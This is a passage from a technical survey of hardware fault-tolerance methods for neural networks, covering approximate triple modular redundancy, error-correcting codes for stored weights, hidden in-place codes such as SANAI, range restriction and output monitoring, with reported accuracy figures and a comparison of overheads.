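Using less precise copies can also reduce TMR's overhead. Saikawa and Tomioka (2024), in *Approximated Triple Modular Redundancy of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Residual Quantization*, run each 8-bit layer beside two copies that use 3 to 7 bits. The copies never match the original exactly, so a checker measures the average difference between the original output and each copy's output. If both differences exceed a threshold, the original layer must be faulty, and one copy's output or the average of both copies' outputs replaces the original output. If only one difference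 exceeds the threshold, that copy is faulty and the network keeps using the original output.

They tested the method on ResNet-20, which has 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without faults, by flipping bits in the outputs of one layer at a time. For the first layer, with two 4-bit copies, accuracy was:

| Chance of a flip in each output value | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
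| 8% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| 12% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 20% | 39.7% | 89.9% |

The protected network does worst at moderate fault rates because the checker misses most faults. The checker averages the difference over a whole layer, so a few large errors among thousands of correct values barely change the average. An error of 64 in one of 16,384 outputs changes it by only 0.004. In the three later layers for which Saikawa and Tomioka report results, 4-bit copies kept accuracy above 90% at every fault rate.

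Saikawa and Tomioka haven't yet measured the hardware overhead, but it can be roughly estimated. Two 4-bit copies of the weights add 100% to the memory needed for the original 8-bit weights, while two 8-bit copies would add 200%. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the product of its input widths, so two 4-bit multipliers add about half the area of one 8-bit multiplier.

A more accurate version also quantizes the rounding error and adds it back. In the first layer, this raised the recovered accuracy from 89.9% to 92.3%. But each copy needs four 4-bit convolutions, which take about as much multiplication as one 8-bit convolution, so running this version all the time loses most of the saving.

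### Codes for stored weights

Copies are an expensive way to protect memory, because an error-correcting code needs far fewer extra bits. To correct one flip among d data bits and r check bits, the checks must distinguish d + r possible positions from the case with no error. This requires

2ʳ ≥ d + r + 1.

One more check bit lets the code detect two flips. For 64 data bits, r is 7, so the code needs eight check bits in total, which add 12.5% to memory. For 16 data bits, it needs six, which add 37.5%.

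Shorter words need more check bits per data bit but tolerate more faults. If each bit flips with a probability of 1 in 1,000, at least two bits flip in about one word in 400 when words are 72 bits long, including check bits, and in about one in 4,400 when they are 22 bits long.

Even these rare double errors can reduce accuracy. The 2025 study *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* applied an error-correcting code separately to each 16-bit weight of a small digit classifier. At a flip rate of 1 in 1,000, an average of fewer than 20 of the 80,680 weights would have two or more flipped bits, but median accuracy was only 66.5%. Setting weights with a detected double error to zero raised it to 98.9%, the same as without faults. The code added 47% to the hardware, and the zeroing added another 0.5 percentage points.

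*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* avoids the 12.5% memory overhead of standard ECC by storing seven check bits in the unused top magnitude bits of small int8 weights. The decoder needs these bits in fixed places, so large weights may appear only in the last of every eight positions. To meet this constraint, the researchers retrained each network and repeatedly clipped large weights in the other positions to 63 or −64. SqueezeNet's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 11.5% after the first step, then recovered fully in about four passes through the training data. The hardware needs only some extra wiring around the usual ECC circuit.

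The hidden code protected the networks as well as standard ECC did. With 1 in 1,000 weight bits flipped, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell by:

| Network | No protection | Standard ECC | In-place ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 21.9 points | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| ResNet18 | 73.0 points | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 64.8 points | 5.4 | 5.2 |

*ESupNNet* argues that hidden codes do have a memory overhead, because a designer could have removed the spare bits instead. The arithmetic supports this for custom hardware, where seven-bit weights with ordinary 12.5% ECC would take up 7.875 bits each, slightly less than the eight bits of the in-place method. On hardware that supports only int8, a designer can't remove the spare bit, so the in-place method does save memory.

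Lee and Yang's method, described in *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network*, removes the need for retraining. On average, networks using it kept their accuracy at bit error rates 15.1 times as high as in-place ECC could handle and 122.5 times as high as weight nulling could. Weight nulling uses a parity bit inside each weight to detect errors, then limits the damage from the faulty weight.

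### Hidden codes at very high error rates

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, November 2026) applies hidden codes to much higher fault rates and to language models. It first flips bits in one layer at a time to find which layers are fragile. For language models, it ranks layers by the size of their weights or by a gradient-based score. It then protects only the top three to five bits of the weights in the fragile layers, using a BCH code, which can correct several flips per word. In the language models, each word holds the top four bits of 12 weights, or 48 data bits, plus 88 check bits, and the code can correct up to 12 flips.

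Storing so many check bits separately would take a lot of memory. SANAI hides them in the low-order bits of the less sensitive layers, called carriers, so the model doesn't grow. A secret key determines how the check bits are encoded and which weights share a word. Neighbouring weights go into different words, which prevents concentrated errors from overwhelming the code. In one test, 500 chosen bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.1% when neighbouring weights shared words, but the same flips left it at 94.9% when the weights were scattered.

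The carrier weights, which hold the check bits, limit how much of a model SANAI can protect. With five check bits per carrier, it can protect about 48% of the weights if it covers the top three bits of each, or about 41% if it covers the top four. In the language-model tests, SANAI protected 40% of the weights.

Hiding five bits in an 8-bit weight leaves only eight possible values for each five-bit pattern, so even the best arrangement changes a weight by about eight steps on average. Rahaman and colleagues state that hiding one bit changes a weight by at most one low-order step, but their experiments hide five. They nevertheless report no loss of accuracy on the CIFAR networks before faults are introduced, a result worth reproducing on other models.

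In tests that assumed the carriers had no faults, SANAI kept most of the image networks within a few points of their normal accuracy with 12% of bits flipped. At that rate, a word of 48 exposed bits has about six flips on average, well below the limit of 12, but flips in the check bits would use up some of this margin. When the carriers had faults at the same rate, ResNet-18's accuracy was 89.3% instead of 93.1%, while the unprotected network's was 10.8%.

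The 12% figure doesn't extend to the language models, which were tested only up to 8%. Perplexity also understates the damage. With 6% of bits flipped in Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity stayed at 7.72, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the drop to runs in which some of the check bits were in damaged layers.

SANAI also has a hardware checker that adds 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator. The checker uses a weaker code and only detects errors, so software then has to repair the weights.

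### Range restriction and output monitoring

Range restriction is much simpler than a code. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduces a version called Ranger. Like the range checks used with duplicated filters, Ranger takes its limits from training data. It applies them after activation functions and after selected layers that follow those functions, such as pooling layers. It replaces any value above its limit with the limit instead of zero.

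Ranger turns a very large error into a smaller one that the rest of the network can often tolerate, though it doesn't restore the correct value. In one test, a fault changed a self-driving car's steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47° without Ranger and to 156.91° with it. Across eight networks, Ranger reduced the share of faults that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44% for classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% for driving networks. The average performance overhead was 0.53%. These tests mainly flipped one bit per run in the arithmetic circuits, on the assumption that ECC or parity protected the memory.

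Range limits don't catch a wrong value that falls inside the normal range. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) tested single bit flips in 32-bit floating-point networks and found that when every value stayed within its limits, the fault changed a correct answer in at most about 2 cases in 10,000. Almost all the harmful weight faults were flips of the highest exponent bit, which is normally 0.

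Int8 has no exponent bits, so a bit flip can leave a wrong value within the normal range, where range restriction misses it. Splitting neurons makes range checks more useful in this format. Suppose a neuron's output is normally between 0 and 100 and should be 20 for a certain input. If the bit worth 64 flips, the output becomes 84, which range restriction does not change. If the neuron is instead split into two halves that each output 10, the same flip changes one half to 74, and a range check detects the error because 74 is above the limit of 63 for a half-size value.

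Geissler and colleagues found that, for errors in weights, replacing out-of-range values with zero worked much better than capping them at a limit, as Ranger does, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. One wrong weight can affect a filter's entire output map, and Ranger may then leave the map full of maximum values. Replacing out-of-range values with zero reduced the share of corrupted answers to about 1% or less, even with ten flipped bits, but took three operations instead of one in the software they used.

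A protection scheme can also check only the network's final output. *ESupNNet* trains a small second network to recognise unusual combinations of class scores. The second network adds 0.32% to 1.13% to the number of parameters and needs no changes to the original network. It missed 5% to 9% of wrong answers caused by single flipped bits and raised false alarms in 3% to 12% of runs with correct answers. If every alarm means reloading the weights and repeating the calculation, false alarms could add much more computation than the extra parameters do.

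### The schemes side by side

The table lists these methods with those from earlier sections. "Exact" means the method preserves the function, apart from any rounding it introduces. Protection against permanent damage to computing circuits assumes that the copies or checks run on different circuits from the faulty one.

| Scheme | Faults covered | Response | Fault-free function | Retraining | Hardware change | Reported overhead |
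|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split neurons with AND | computation, some permanent damage | corrects flips from 0 to 1 | exact | no | correction unit | 17.9% more neurons in MLP-7 |
| Duplicated filters with range checks | stored weights | approximate correction | nearly exact | only after pruning | none | 6.7–12% more time than range checks alone |
| Replicated hidden groups | stuck weights and links | outweighs the error | same answers | no | none beyond the copies | at least 200% more hidden units for complete tolerance |
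| Redundant residues | computation, damage to one unit | corrects | exact | no | a unit for each modulus, decoder | 50% more analogue units for two extra moduli (calculated) |
| Checksums | computation, permanent damage, some weight errors | detects; extra sums correct | exact | no | none | 4–8% more time for image networks |
| Projection Healing | stored weights | approximate correction | approximate | yes | none | 2–2.5 times the arithmetic in a typical layer |
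| Rotation | stored weights | spreads the error | exact | no | none | 0.5–14.1% more time |
| Full TMR | computation, permanent damage; weights if stored three times | corrects | exact | no | copies and voter | about 200% more hardware |
| Selective TMR | faults in chosen neurons | corrects | approximate because of pruning | no | none | 0.01–22.56% more memory, after pruning |
| Approximate TMR | computation, permanent damage | approximate correction | nearly exact | no | low-precision copies, checker | about 100% more weight memory with 4-bit copies (calculated) |
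| ECC on 64-bit words | stored weights, one stuck bit per word | corrects one flip, detects two | exact | no | check bits, decoder | 12.5% more memory |
| In-place ECC | stored weights, one stuck bit per word | corrects one flip, detects two | approximate | yes | wiring to decoder | no extra memory |
| Value-aware parity | stored weights | corrects | approximate | no | decoder | less parity storage than ordinary ECC |
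| SANAI | stored weights in fragile layers | corrects up to 12 flips per word | approximate | no | optional checker | no extra memory; 0.41% more area for detection |
| Ranger | computation, some weight errors | limits large errors | nearly exact | no | none | 0.53% performance overhead |
| ESupNNet | stored weights | detects wrong answers | exact | second network only | none | 0.32–1.13% more parameters |

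The figures in the last column are not comparable enough to rank these methods. The same kind of single-error code adds 12.5% to memory for 64-bit words but 47% to hardware when it protects each 16-bit weight separately. Selective TMR with the same settings added 22.56% to the memory of one network and 0.01% to that of another. Some figures include savings from pruning, and others leave out the overhead of repairing detected errors.

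The methods were also tested against different faults. Ranger's main tests flipped one bit per run, in-place ECC was tested with up to 1 flip in 1,000 stored bits, and SANAI was tested with 12 in 100 but with clean carriers. A method that does well in one of these tests may fail in another. A fair comparison would use the same network, hardware and faults for every method, and would include recovery time.

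Designers often care more about meeting a time limit than about which scheme has the lowest overhead. Chen and colleagues cite a self-driving car that must process each image within 33 milliseconds. Its detector takes 25.5 milliseconds, so protection can add at most about 29% to the running time. Ranger and checksums would fit easily if their overheads on this detector were similar to those reported elsewhere, but repeating the whole calculation would exceed the limit.

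### Which methods work well together

Duplicating a multiplication can catch arithmetic errors, which ECC does not cover, but it misses errors in a stored weight that both copies read. If that weight has changed from 52 to −76, two working multipliers will produce the same wrong product. Storing a separate weight for each copy would expose the error, but ECC does so with much less memory.

*ESupNNet* describes checksums as unsuitable for errors in stored weights because checksums protect operations. This is true only if the software recalculates the check weights from the damaged weights, since check weights stored before the damage reveal the change.

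Checksums miss errors that arise in the activation function, after the linear check, but range restriction can limit them. Checksums can detect a false zero, which range restriction does not catch. Both may miss a small error.

Permanent memory faults weaken error-correcting codes (ECC) over time. A bit stuck at the wrong value uses up the one correction available in its word, so the next flip in that word leaves two errors, which the code cannot correct. Moving the data to another memory location restores full protection, but rewriting it in place does not.

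Splitting could also work with in-place ECC. Halving a neuron's integer weights makes room in them for the check bits without retraining, and the spare bit in the halved outputs is still available for detecting computation errors. If the engineer instead halves the scale to avoid rounding errors, the integers stay the same and may not have room for the check bits.
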